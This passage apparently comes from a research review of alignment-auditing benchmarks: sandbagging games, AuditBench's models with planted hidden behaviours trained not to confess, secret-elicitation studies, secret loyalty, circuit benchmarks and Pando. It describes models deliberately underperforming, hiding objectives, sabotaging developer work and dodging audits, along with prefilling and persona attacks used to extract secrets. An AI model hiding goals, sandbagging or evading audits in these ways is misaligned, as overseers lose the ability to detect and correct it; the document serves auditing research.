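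In a harder test, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators received five models, two of which were sandbagging. A model *sandbags* when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could, as it might do to hide a dangerous ability. The two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were Llama models with 70 billion parameters that had learned to imitate the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Cedar did this on many tasks unless a meaningless string of tokens came first. Oak did it only on hacking challenges, and only when the list of available tools was indented by the usual four spaces instead of two.

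The other three models were benign, but their builders wanted them to cause false alarms. One used too many double negatives, because the builders had seen such phrasing set off deception probes. Another was the 8-billion-parameter model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look larger than it was.

After 160 person-hours, the investigators had classified one of the five models correctly. They had cleared Cedar, which was a sandbagger, and accused all three innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they got two right, still fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing. Their deception probes pointed to one sandbagger but also reacted to innocent models, so the investigators put little trust in them. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved innocent models too,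 so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

In the game with the hidden objective, there was always something to find. In the game Taylor and colleagues designed, players could also lose by wrongly suspecting a model, which is a risk in real audits too.

### AuditBench

Expert investigators are scarce, and each can audit a given model only once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models for an automated investigator to audit. Each is a Llama 3.3 70B model that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

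Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, a model learns from 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 documents that describe how the behaviour was discovered in PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models confessed readily, so the researchers trained them against confession, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught a model to imitate answers with the confessions edited out. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and the resulting models confessed less. Fourteen behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models.

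The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It works until it has written 25,000 tokens and then submits ten guesses. Another language model checks whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool configurations, the simplest of which only let the agent chat with the model.

Four configurations added a black-box tool:

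- *Prefilling* makes the model begin its answer with words the agent chooses, such as "My real goal is".
- *User persona sampling* has the model write the user's next message, because it may have learned to keep the secret only when it speaks as the assistant.
- *Text completion* drops the conversation format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- Petri, an automated testing tool, supplies conversations from a range of risky scenarios.

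Five configurations each added one white-box tool: an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle, or one of two steering vectors. One vector was meant to make the model more honest, and the other imitated the effect of prefilling a confession. The last three configurations were *scaffolded* versions of prefilling, persona sampling and text completion, in which a second language model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at once and the agent read all the results.

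| Added to ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, persona sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

On average, the white-box tools helped only with the easiest group of models.

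| Planting method | Training against confession | Effect of adding a white-box tool (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Success rises from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | SFT | Almost none, at about 34% either way |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Models trained with both transcripts and KTO were the hardest. The agent found their behaviour in 22.2% of runs on average, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The white-box tools may have performed poorly on KTO models partly because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on 12 models that had all received SFT.

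Scaffolded text completion, the best-scoring black-box method, also performs unevenly. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on transcript-trained models. A model that learned about its behaviour from raw text is likely to reproduce it when continuing raw text, which would explain the gap.

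### Why evidence does not always lead to an answer

Several tools produced useful evidence, but the agent failed to turn it into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three causes.

Agents under-use their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of good inputs and keep trying them.

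Noisy tools also distract agents from asking questions that would have worked. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of these agents used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents then investigated these faults. On the easiest group, Petri lowered the success rate by 5 points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

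Finally, thinking of the right hypothesis is harder than recognising evidence for it. One model, when given an impossible programming problem, writes code that only returns the expected answers to the visible tests. The SAE showed entries about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

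A tool can make a large difference when the evidence suggests a good question. With chat alone, the agent discovered one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. SAE entries about AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about policy, and it found the bias in 8 runs. The activation oracle still did better, with 14 successes, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion had 15 each.

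### The tool or its user?

AuditBench measures a tool and its user together. Ordinary and scaffolded text completion give the same access to the model, but ordinary completion leaves the success rate at about 35%, while scaffolded completion raises it to 58%. A poor score for the logit lens could mean that its output contains little evidence, or that Claude Haiku 4.5 could not make sense of it.

Scores also depend on how well the tool is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of honesty steering that uses different training examples and applies the vector differently. On AuditBench's document-trained models, agents with this version succeeded in about 83–91% of runs, compared with 35–39% for the original tool. Honesty steering had been the worst technique in the benchmark, but on these models the new version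 is about as good as scaffolded text completion. A low AuditBench score is therefore a weak reason to abandon a technique.

Sheshadri and colleagues also run a test without the agent. A judge who knows the planted behaviour reads each piece of a tool's output and decides whether it points to that behaviour. This measures the tool more directly, but it inflates the score, because a hint is much easier to recognise when one knows the answer. Reporting both scores would be more informative than reporting either alone. A tool that does well with the judge but badly with the agent may need only a better interface, while one that does badly with both is probably of little use.

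People can also overlook evidence that a tool has found, but in one recent auditing game a researcher caught what an automated auditor's reports had left out. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed two harmless models with three that sabotaged Anthropic's work and had not been trained to hide it. Working alone, the automated auditor exposed one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two saboteurs did not. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations correctly identified all five models within two hours.

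### Training models to report on themselves

The highest overall score reported on AuditBench came from supervised learning. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. They then trained a single *adapter*, a small set of extra weights, that makes any of these copies describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter was not trained on AuditBench models, but attaching it to them helped the agent succeed in 59% of runs.

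Shenoy and colleagues compare this with 53% for the next-best tool, but AuditBench now reports 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. The two figures may also come from different versions of the models, because Sheshadri and colleagues retrained some of them after finding a fault in the data.

The adapter also made an open copy of the model from the 2025 game report 16 of its 52 biases, compared with 2 without it. The adapter never revealed the objective the human teams had to find, which was getting high scores from reward models. It is not an interpretability method by Marks's definition either, since people can use it without understanding the model's computation.

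### Extracting a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied a narrower version of the task, in which the secret is a particular fact. They trained three types of model:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- The side-constraint model follows an instruction written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, but refuses to decode it for the user.
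- The user-gender model answers as if the user were a woman (or a man, in another version) and denies knowing the user's gender.

The auditor was a smaller language model that received a prompt, the audited model's answer, the output of one method and the type of secret to look for. When the secret was the user's gender, there were only two possible answers, so guessing would succeed half the time.

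One white-box method listed the most likely words according to the logit lens. Another picked SAE entries by the score

$$\text{score}(f)=\left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $a_f(i)$ is the activity of entry $f$ at token $i$, $S$ is the set of tokens examined, and $d_f$ is how often the entry is active in general text. The logarithm favours unusual entries. With natural logarithms, it multiplies the average activity by about 4.6 for an entry active on 1% of tokens, but by only 0.7 for one active on half of them.

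The logit lens and the SAE improved the auditor's guesses on ordinary questions in most settings. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same methods to the original models. The methods helped only in the Base64 setting, where the original model could already decode some instructions. This control shows that the useful information came from the planted secret rather than from the auditor's prior expectations.

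Black-box techniques worked better than white-box methods when the auditor asked for the secret directly, though white-box methods still helped. Prefilling and persona sampling then succeeded more than 90% of the time for the Base64 instruction and the user's gender. A model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it.

Nearly every method failed on the Taboo model, apparently because training had suppressed the secret English word. Prefilling worked notably better when the prompt asked for the word in another language. The results also depend on how the researchers trained the model. In an earlier draft, they had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training data, and white-box methods looked unrealistically good.

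### Confessions and quirks that nobody planted

A model's confession can match the planted behaviour by accident. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about four AuditBench behaviours, none of which had been planted in it. It confessed to each on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. An open copy of the model from the 2025 game, built on the same Llama model, gave contradictory answers. It said that it had a hidden objective, that it had no secret objective, and that it had a secret objective to take over the world. An investigator can learn little from such answers without knowing how an unmodified model responds.

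The planted models may also not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of test models and found limited evidence that they do. A model might learn to invent citations and to deny inventing them as two unconnected habits. A white-box method would then have no concealed belief to find, so failing to find one would not count against the method.

Sheshadri and colleagues take confessions their models made before being trained not to confess as a sign that the models were aware of their behaviours. The confessions are some evidence of awareness, since the researchers counted only descriptions of the actual behaviour, given in response to prompts that did not mention it. They are weaker evidence for the models trained on documents, because those documents contained such descriptions.

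Sometimes a model barely shows the behaviour planted in it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models. Only seven displayed their behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 Llama models display their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model, but a faint behaviour could still make a good investigator seem ineffective.

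The opposite problem arises when the original model also shows the planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that the smallest model trained to be secretly loyal to someone acted on that loyalty in 40% of test conversations, even when the auditor knew whom it served and what triggered the behaviour. The same model without the loyalty training gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. An investigator who reported loyalty in the trained model would have been correct, but without good evidence.

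Some true findings are missing from the answer key, such as the shorter answers of the model trained on risky financial advice. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their original KTO models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. They traced this to a fault in the training data, corrected it and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported this behaviour would have been marked wrong under the answer key. The models also retain any quirks of the original Llama model.

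Control models and checks on new prompts would help here, as they do in model diffing. Another possible check, from Kane and colleagues, is to train a small share of a model's adapter weights, typically 3–25%, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. Models that already have the behaviour in hidden form learn to show it more readily than models that do not. This method separated five test models from their controls after ten prefilling and persona attacks had failed. Because it requires a suspected behaviour, it is better suited to checking a model's confession than to discovering an unknown behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

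### Verdict by the five criteria

Researchers know what they tried to plant, but they are less certain what the model does and know little about what it believes. The sandbagging game has the most reliable ground truth, because its builders could unlock each sandbagger with a password and measure the difference in performance.

Withholding the secret stops investigators from training on examples of it, but they can build hundreds of practice models with other secrets and train on those, as Shenoy and colleagues did. The task is therefore only partly resistant to plain supervised learning. An adapter trained this way can still be used in an audit, but its success is not evidence for interpretability.

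The task is highly relevant to safety because it closely resembles something developers already do, but it is less realistic than it looks. AuditBench's investigator knows that each model has a planted behaviour and can submit nine wrong guesses without penalty, whereas a real auditor may be examining a harmless model and has to justify every accusation. AuditBench's models may also contain the conspicuous traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves. Adding harmless models, as Taylor and colleagues did, and penalising false alarms would make the task more like a real audit.

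Finding the behaviour requires little understanding of the model's internals. An agent can notice flattery by chatting with the model, and on most models the best tools help the agent ask better questions. Even a gain from a white-box tool may be an elicitation confounder, meaning that good questioning would have achieved as much, and only a controlled comparison can rule this out. The rise from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models is therefore weak evidence for interpretability. A white-box tool that clearly beat scaffolded questioning on the transcript-trained KTO models would be much stronger evidence.

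## Recovering planted decision rules and circuits

A behaviour such as flattery has no exact definition, so a judge has to decide whether an investigator's guess matches what researchers planted. Researchers can score a method more precisely if they plant an algorithm or a decision rule instead, because they can write down the right answer in full.

### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

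*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) converts short programs directly into transformer weights. One program calculates the fraction of tokens up to each position that are the letter x. For "xacx", it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the resulting network, one layer marks each token as x or not x, and an attention head then averages the marks up to the current position. Because the network's algorithm is known, an interpretability method that describes a different one is wrong.

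Networks made this way look very unlike trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and each concept has its own activations. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to follow known programs internally. They ran the program and the network on one input, replaced an intermediate value in both with its value on another input, and rewarded the network for giving the same output as the program. They also replaced values outside the planned circuit and penalised any change in the output, because an earlier version of the training had let the rest of the network influence the answer.

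This produced 86 small networks with known circuits. Those circuits may be slightly less exact than they seem, since setting some components outside them to zero affected the output. The training also left very small gradients, which may have disadvantaged some of the tested methods.

### Circuits in natural models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that mostly uses ordinary models, whose circuits nobody knows. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". A method ranks the connections in the network by importance. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the signals on all the others with signals from a different prompt. It then calculates the circuit's *faithfulness*:

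$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the alternative, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the whole network, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every signal replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the whole network, 0 with every signal replaced and 3 for the circuit, then $f$ is 0.75. One of the benchmark's two circuit scores measures how far $f$ is from 1 across many circuit sizes, so a score of 0 is best.

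The benchmark also includes one model trained to contain a known circuit, where a method's ranking can be compared with the truth. A method that measures each connection's effect separately had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, at 0.02, but its AUC on the known circuit was 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for a random ranking. The models differ, and Mueller and colleagues gave this slow method fewer examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading. But it shows that a method can do very well on faithfulness in one model and fail to find the right circuit in another.

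Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness score more directly by comparing circuits of equal size in the same model. They counted a circuit as better if it matched the full model's answers to new prompts more often. Among circuits found by four automatic methods in natural models, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13–24% of pairs. On one InterpBench network, they compared the known circuit with altered versions of it, replacing signals from outside each circuit with zeros. The worse circuit scored higher in 72% of these comparisons, and in those cases it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better one.

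The likely cause is that replacing signals from outside the circuit gives the remaining components inputs they would never normally receive. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the preference reversed in 96. However, their measure of behaviour also replaces these outside signals, so it is not a fully independent check.

Different circuits can also score equally well. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that three methods got perfect scores on one such test for the Mary and John task in GPT-2, but found only 9 or 10 of the 15 attention heads in the published circuit. That circuit itself came from interpretability research, so it can't be used to decide which account is right.

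Finding a circuit therefore has an exact answer only in networks built to contain a known one. In other models, the score depends on researchers' choices, such as what replaces the removed signals. This is partly why Google DeepMind's team excludes goals like finding a circuit.

MIB's other track has a similar difficulty. Methods must locate a particular variable, such as the 1 that people carry when they add 17 and 25. If a method has found this variable, replacing it with the 0 carried in 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best result on Llama 3.1 8B was 65% agreement with such predictions, and results on Gemma-2-2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may not contain a carrying variable at all, in which case the benchmark's predictions are wrong. On tasks with clearer results, a method trained on the intended variable did best, and SAE features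 were no better than individual neurons.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that more flexible, non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track. These methods may find variables that simpler ones miss, but they can also more easily construct a variable that the model doesn't use.

### A hidden rule and ten answers

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided these problems in *Pando* by asking for predictions of a model's behaviour, which any method can attempt. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each model decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input always has ten named fields. For a car, five are numbers, such as price and fuel economy, and five have two possible values, such as new or used.

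The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A tree of depth 1 might output "yes" for any car that gets at most 32 miles per gallon. A deeper tree checks one field and then another, and the cut-off for the second can depend on the result of the first. A tree of depth 4 uses four fields but contains 15 tests.

For each scenario and depth, there are three kinds of model:

- Some learned to give a truthful reason after each answer.
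- Some learned to give only the answer.
- Some learned to give a false reason, based on a second tree that uses none of the same fields.

There are 20 models of each kind for every combination of the three scenarios and four depths, or 720 in total. Zhong and colleagues kept a model only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of new inputs.

An agent, GPT-5.1, receives ten inputs with the model's answers and, in most versions, the output of one tool on those inputs. It writes down its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 more inputs. The score is the share of the model's answers on those 90 inputs that GPT-4.1 predicts correctly. The agent cannot choose the inputs or ask for more, so each tool has to provide useful information beyond the same ten examples.

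### The elicitation confounder and its limit

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando to address the *elicitation confounder*. An agent with an SAE may discover a model's rule more often than one without, but the SAE was unnecessary if the model would have stated the rule when asked. AuditBench is vulnerable to this confounder because its agent can question the models freely. Pando controls for it by varying how useful a model's own explanation is for finding the rule.

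They also prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy of the best possible predictor that has only the ten examples, the model's explanation and the new input. Let $A_1$ be the accuracy of the best one that also has the tool's output. Then

$$0\le A_1-A_0\le\sqrt{I/2}$$

The quantity $I$ is the average information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to the new input, beyond what the predictor already had. It is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If a tool adds 0.005 nats, the best possible accuracy rises by at most $\sqrt{0.0025}=0.05$, or 5 percentage points. If it adds no information, the best possible accuracy cannot rise.

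The proof starts from the best predictor, which always picks the likelier answer. If it gives "yes" a probability $p$, it is right with probability $\tfrac12+|p-\tfrac12|$. Learning the tool's output changes $p$, and accuracy cannot rise by more than the average size of that change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most the square root of half the information gained, and averaging over all cases gives the formula.

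A tool can add information without improving accuracy. Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and a tool's output is equally likely to raise this to 0.8 or lower it to 0.6. The best answer is "yes" in both cases, so accuracy stays at 70%. The tool adds about 0.024 nats of information, for which the formula would allow a gain of up to 11 percentage points in accuracy.

The limit also applies only to the best possible predictor, and GPT-5.1 may miss patterns in the ten examples. A tool could raise GPT-5.1's score by pointing out one of these patterns, without adding any information. A higher score therefore doesn't by itself show that the tool revealed something new.

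### Results

The figures below are averages over all depths and scenarios. The plain gradient method measures how much the model's preference for "yes" shifts when part of the input changes slightly, and *relevance patching* is a more elaborate version of it. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another and the answer.

| What the agent used | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
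|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Answers and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Answers and SAE entries | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
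| Voting among decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Questioning did best when models explained themselves truthfully, but did slightly worse than using no tool when they lied. When explanations were absent or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing never added more than half a point, and circuit tracing sometimes lowered the score by about 2 points.

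The last row makes the success of gradients less impressive. Its method uses neither a language model nor the internals of the model under study. It generates 200,000 decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on models with false explanations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the voting method has the information that the rule is a decision tree and the agents do not. But it shows that GPT-5.1 didn't use all the useful information in the ten answers, so some of the gain from gradients may come from help with reasoning.

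Gradients were clearly better at identifying which fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that the rule used with the share of the rule's fields that were named. Without explanations, relevance patching scored 78%, tree voting 68%, and the agent with only the ten answers 62%.

This did not always lead to better predictions. On rules of depth 4, relevance patching raised the F1 score from 34% to 57%, but accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The agent knew more about which fields mattered but still had too few examples to work out 15 tests. The advantage was largest when the agent had three examples instead of ten. Relevance patching then added about 10 points of accuracy for models without truthful explanations.

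Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the gradient-based agent. The research agent tried 78 versions, including some with SAEs and probes. The best version improved on relevance patching by only one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and used no new kind of internal evidence.

### What a model represents and what it uses

A model has to represent a car's brand to process the description, even if its rule depends only on price. A tool that detects the brand is correct about what the model represents, but this doesn't help predict the decision.

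To see which kind of information each tool provides, Zhong and colleagues used it to score every field. For gradients, the score was the total influence of the words in the field, and for SAEs, it was the summed activity of entries whose descriptions mention the field. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, and how much more by also knowing whether the rule used that field. This analysis covered the five two-valued fields of 80 car-buying models.

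| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE entries chosen for being active here but rare in general | 32.9% | 0.2% |
| SAE entries chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave a field such as a car's condition much the same score in every model, whether or not the model's decision depended on it. Some SAE entries responded to BMWs or to car safety, but GPT-5.1 could not tell from them whether the brand mattered. Gradients measure influence on the answer, so a field the rule ignores should get a low score.

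A second analysis of all ten fields gave the same result. Relevance patching distinguished fields in the rule from other fields with an average AUC of 0.90, and plain gradients with 0.85. The SAE methods and the logit lens were at about 0.50, which is chance. These AUCs are better evidence that gradients reveal something about the model than the accuracy figures are, because they don't depend on how well GPT-5.1 reasons.

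The result is less conclusive about SAEs, because this analysis would miss any entry that responds to a combination of fields that matters to the decision but whose description mentions none of them. It does show that the written descriptions, which an auditor would normally read, contain almost no information about the rule.

### Does failure here predict failure elsewhere?

Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. Gupta and colleagues make almost the same claim about InterpBench. The argument is plausible where the simple setting removes a difficulty found in real audits. For example, an auditor usually has to work out which features of a situation might matter, but Pando lists all ten.

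But that list also removes a possible advantage of SAEs, which seem most useful for suggesting concepts nobody has thought of. Labelled fields suit gradient methods particularly well, because the researcher can add up the influence of the words in each field. A method's failure on Pando doesn't predict failure in a harder setting if that setting offers something the method needs and Pando lacks.

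The models may be part of the problem. They have 2 billion parameters and learned a narrow task that ends in a single word. The SAEs came from the original Gemma model and may have had no features for a rule added later. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning did not help the SAEs, which is some evidence against this explanation. However, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 Pando models with a different method and found that the logit lens tended to improve most where general abilities did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the logit lens might do better on less damaged models.

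Pando's most artificial restriction is that the queries are fixed. An auditor who could choose the inputs would change one field at a time and see whether the answer changed. Zhong and colleagues used this method to establish which fields each model used, running 10,000 trials per field without access to the model's internals. A real auditor would have little need for the tools Pando compares on this task, even though the comparison is a fair fight in Marks's sense.

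The negative results are therefore good evidence against the claim that current SAE descriptions, logit-lens readings and circuit traces help a capable language model predict a small model's decisions from a few examples. They are weaker evidence about whether these methods help find an unexpected goal in a large model.

### Verdict by the five criteria

Pando has excellent ground truth about behaviour, since the evaluator knows the rule and can check every prediction against the model's answer. It doesn't provide ground truth about the mechanism, because a network can follow a decision tree without computing its steps in order. Tracr and InterpBench provide ground truth about mechanisms, but only for tiny artificial networks. In natural models, circuit tasks have no independently known correct answer.

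Plain supervised learning does poorly on Pando because ten examples are too few; an ordinary logistic regression reached only about 64%. This protection depends on the limit on queries. Someone could also get around it by building practice models with other rules and training on those, as Shenoy and colleagues did for hidden behaviours.

The task is relevant to safety because we may need to predict the behavior of a model whose explanations nobody can trust. The policy scenario, which includes fields such as whether logging is on, is closer to this concern than the car-buying scenario. But all three scenarios gave similar results, so the safety vocabulary probably makes little difference to what the task measures. The task is not very realistic, for the reasons already given, and InterpBench is even less so.

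Pando is more sensitive to understanding than most of the other tasks because it separates what can be learned by questioning the model from what can be learned from its internals. Accuracy alone is still a weak measure, since voting among trees comes close to the best white-box method. The F1 score for identifying fields is more informative. A stronger version would let every agent choose its own queries and use rules that depend on something the input doesn't label, such as whether the user seems to be lying.

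## How the making of a test model changes the result

A tool may find a planted behaviour because the tool is good, or because the researchers planted the behaviour in a way that made it easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by planting the same behaviours in several ways and running the same tools on all the models. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that success on AuditBench depended on the training method, but they had not made sure that the models showed their behaviours equally often.

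### Three quirks and seven recipes

The study uses three harmless habits, or quirks. One model treats eight false facts about baking cakes as true, another tends to recommend Italian dishes when people ask about food, and a third brings up submarines whenever the subject is military.

Six of the seven training recipes start from a finished chat model and fine-tune it on material about the quirk. The material is synthetic documents, example conversations, or pairs of answers that teach the model to prefer one over the other (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Each kind comes in a plain version and a version mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

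The remaining recipe, *integrated* training, adds the quirk during the model's ordinary training instead of afterwards. This was possible because the developers of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, published its training data, including 378,301 preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues repeated the preference stage after changing or adding less than 2.5% of the data. For the Italian food quirk, a language model rewrote the preferred answers to some food questions to favour Italian dishes. For the cake quirk, the researchers added pairs of answers that differed only in one false fact.

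Combining three quirks, seven recipes and two base models (OLMo and Google's Gemma 3 1B) gives 42 models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake recipes with the training data in a different order, and five submarine models use data from a different source, for a total of 61. The integrated recipe is less realistic for Gemma because the researchers could only add a round of OLMo's preference training to a model Google had already finished training.

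They also made 96 *distilled* models, each a student trained on a teacher model's answers. The student always had a different architecture from its teacher, so OLMo students learned from Gemma teachers and Gemma students from OLMo teachers. The teachers included a model from each recipe and an ordinary model prompted to show the quirk.

### Why the behaviour rates have to match

Suppose one recipe produces a model that mentions submarines in 80% of its answers about military subjects, and another produces a model that does so in 30%. If a tool does better on the first model, that may only be because the behaviour is stronger. A behaviour and its traces tend to strengthen or weaken together. When Minder and colleagues trained models on fewer documents about a false fact, both the traces and the models' belief in the fact became weaker.

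Szablewski and colleagues therefore measured how often each model showed its quirk on 435 relevant prompts. They adjusted the amount of training data and the learning rate (the size of each training update) until the other recipes produced quirk rates close to that of the integrated recipe. The OLMo models in the main comparison showed the cake quirk in 23–31% of answers, the Italian food quirk in 9–15% and the submarine quirk in 75–81%. Before this training, the rates were about 3%, 3% and 21%.

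The recipes needed very different amounts of data to produce similar behaviour. The integrated submarine model was trained on about 385,000 preference pairs, roughly 7,000 of them about the quirk. The plain preference recipe needed only 368 pairs, all about the quirk, at four times the learning rate.

Two further checks ruled out simpler explanations for a tool's success. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, no trained model in the main comparison showed its quirk in more than 1% of answers. The researchers also had a language model guess the quirk from ordinary answers. Its guesses were too accurate for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

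Two models that show a quirk at the same rate can still behave differently. One might mention a submarine in passing while the other spends a paragraph on it, and both would count as showing the quirk.

### Equal behaviour, unequal scores

The logit lens results for OLMo show how much the recipe can matter. The researchers applied the lens to the difference between each model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint, then added up the probability it gave to quirk-related words among its 100 most likely words. The table gives the result at the best of three layers.

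| Recipe | Submarine quirk: rate | Submarine quirk: lens score | Italian food quirk: rate | Italian food quirk: lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 80.5% | 3.4% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 77.5% | 9.5% | 12.9% | 1.9% |
| Preference pairs, plain | 74.9% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 0.9% |
| Conversations, mixed | 76.6% | 16.2% | 9.2% | 0.1% |
| Conversations, plain | 75.2% | 68.7% | 11.3% | 0.1% |

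The integrated submarine model mentions submarines slightly more often than the model trained on plain conversations, but its lens score is only about one-twentieth as high. For Italian food, the order of the recipes is almost exactly reversed. Many of the lower scores may be noise, but there is no sign that a recipe that makes one quirk easy to read will do the same for another.

Activation oracles and steering gave somewhat more consistent results. The oracles described activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk, and a language model that did not know the quirk tried to identify it from those descriptions. In the steering test, a language model compared steered answers with normal ones. The integrated model was usually the hardest or second-hardest to interpret with both methods.

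Submarine models trained on newly generated data were harder to read than those trained on data adapted from existing collections, even though both showed the quirk at similar rates. Changing the base model also sometimes changed the order of the recipes. The order was similar on OLMo and Gemma for submarines with activation oracles and for Italian food with steering, but not for the other two combinations.

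Distillation made quirks harder to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk correctly 16.3% of the time in distilled models, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones. The researchers distilled in both directions between OLMo and Gemma, so the gap is probably not due only to one architecture being harder to read. A tool's success on a directly trained model may therefore be weak evidence that it will work on a model that learned the same quirk from another model's answers.

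### Does unrelated data hide a behaviour?

Minder and colleagues advised researchers to mix unrelated text into a test model's training data because this had weakened the traces in their experiments. Szablewski and colleagues found a less consistent effect. Their clearest results on this question came from activation oracles. With these, mixing made the quirk harder to read in four cases and easier in two.

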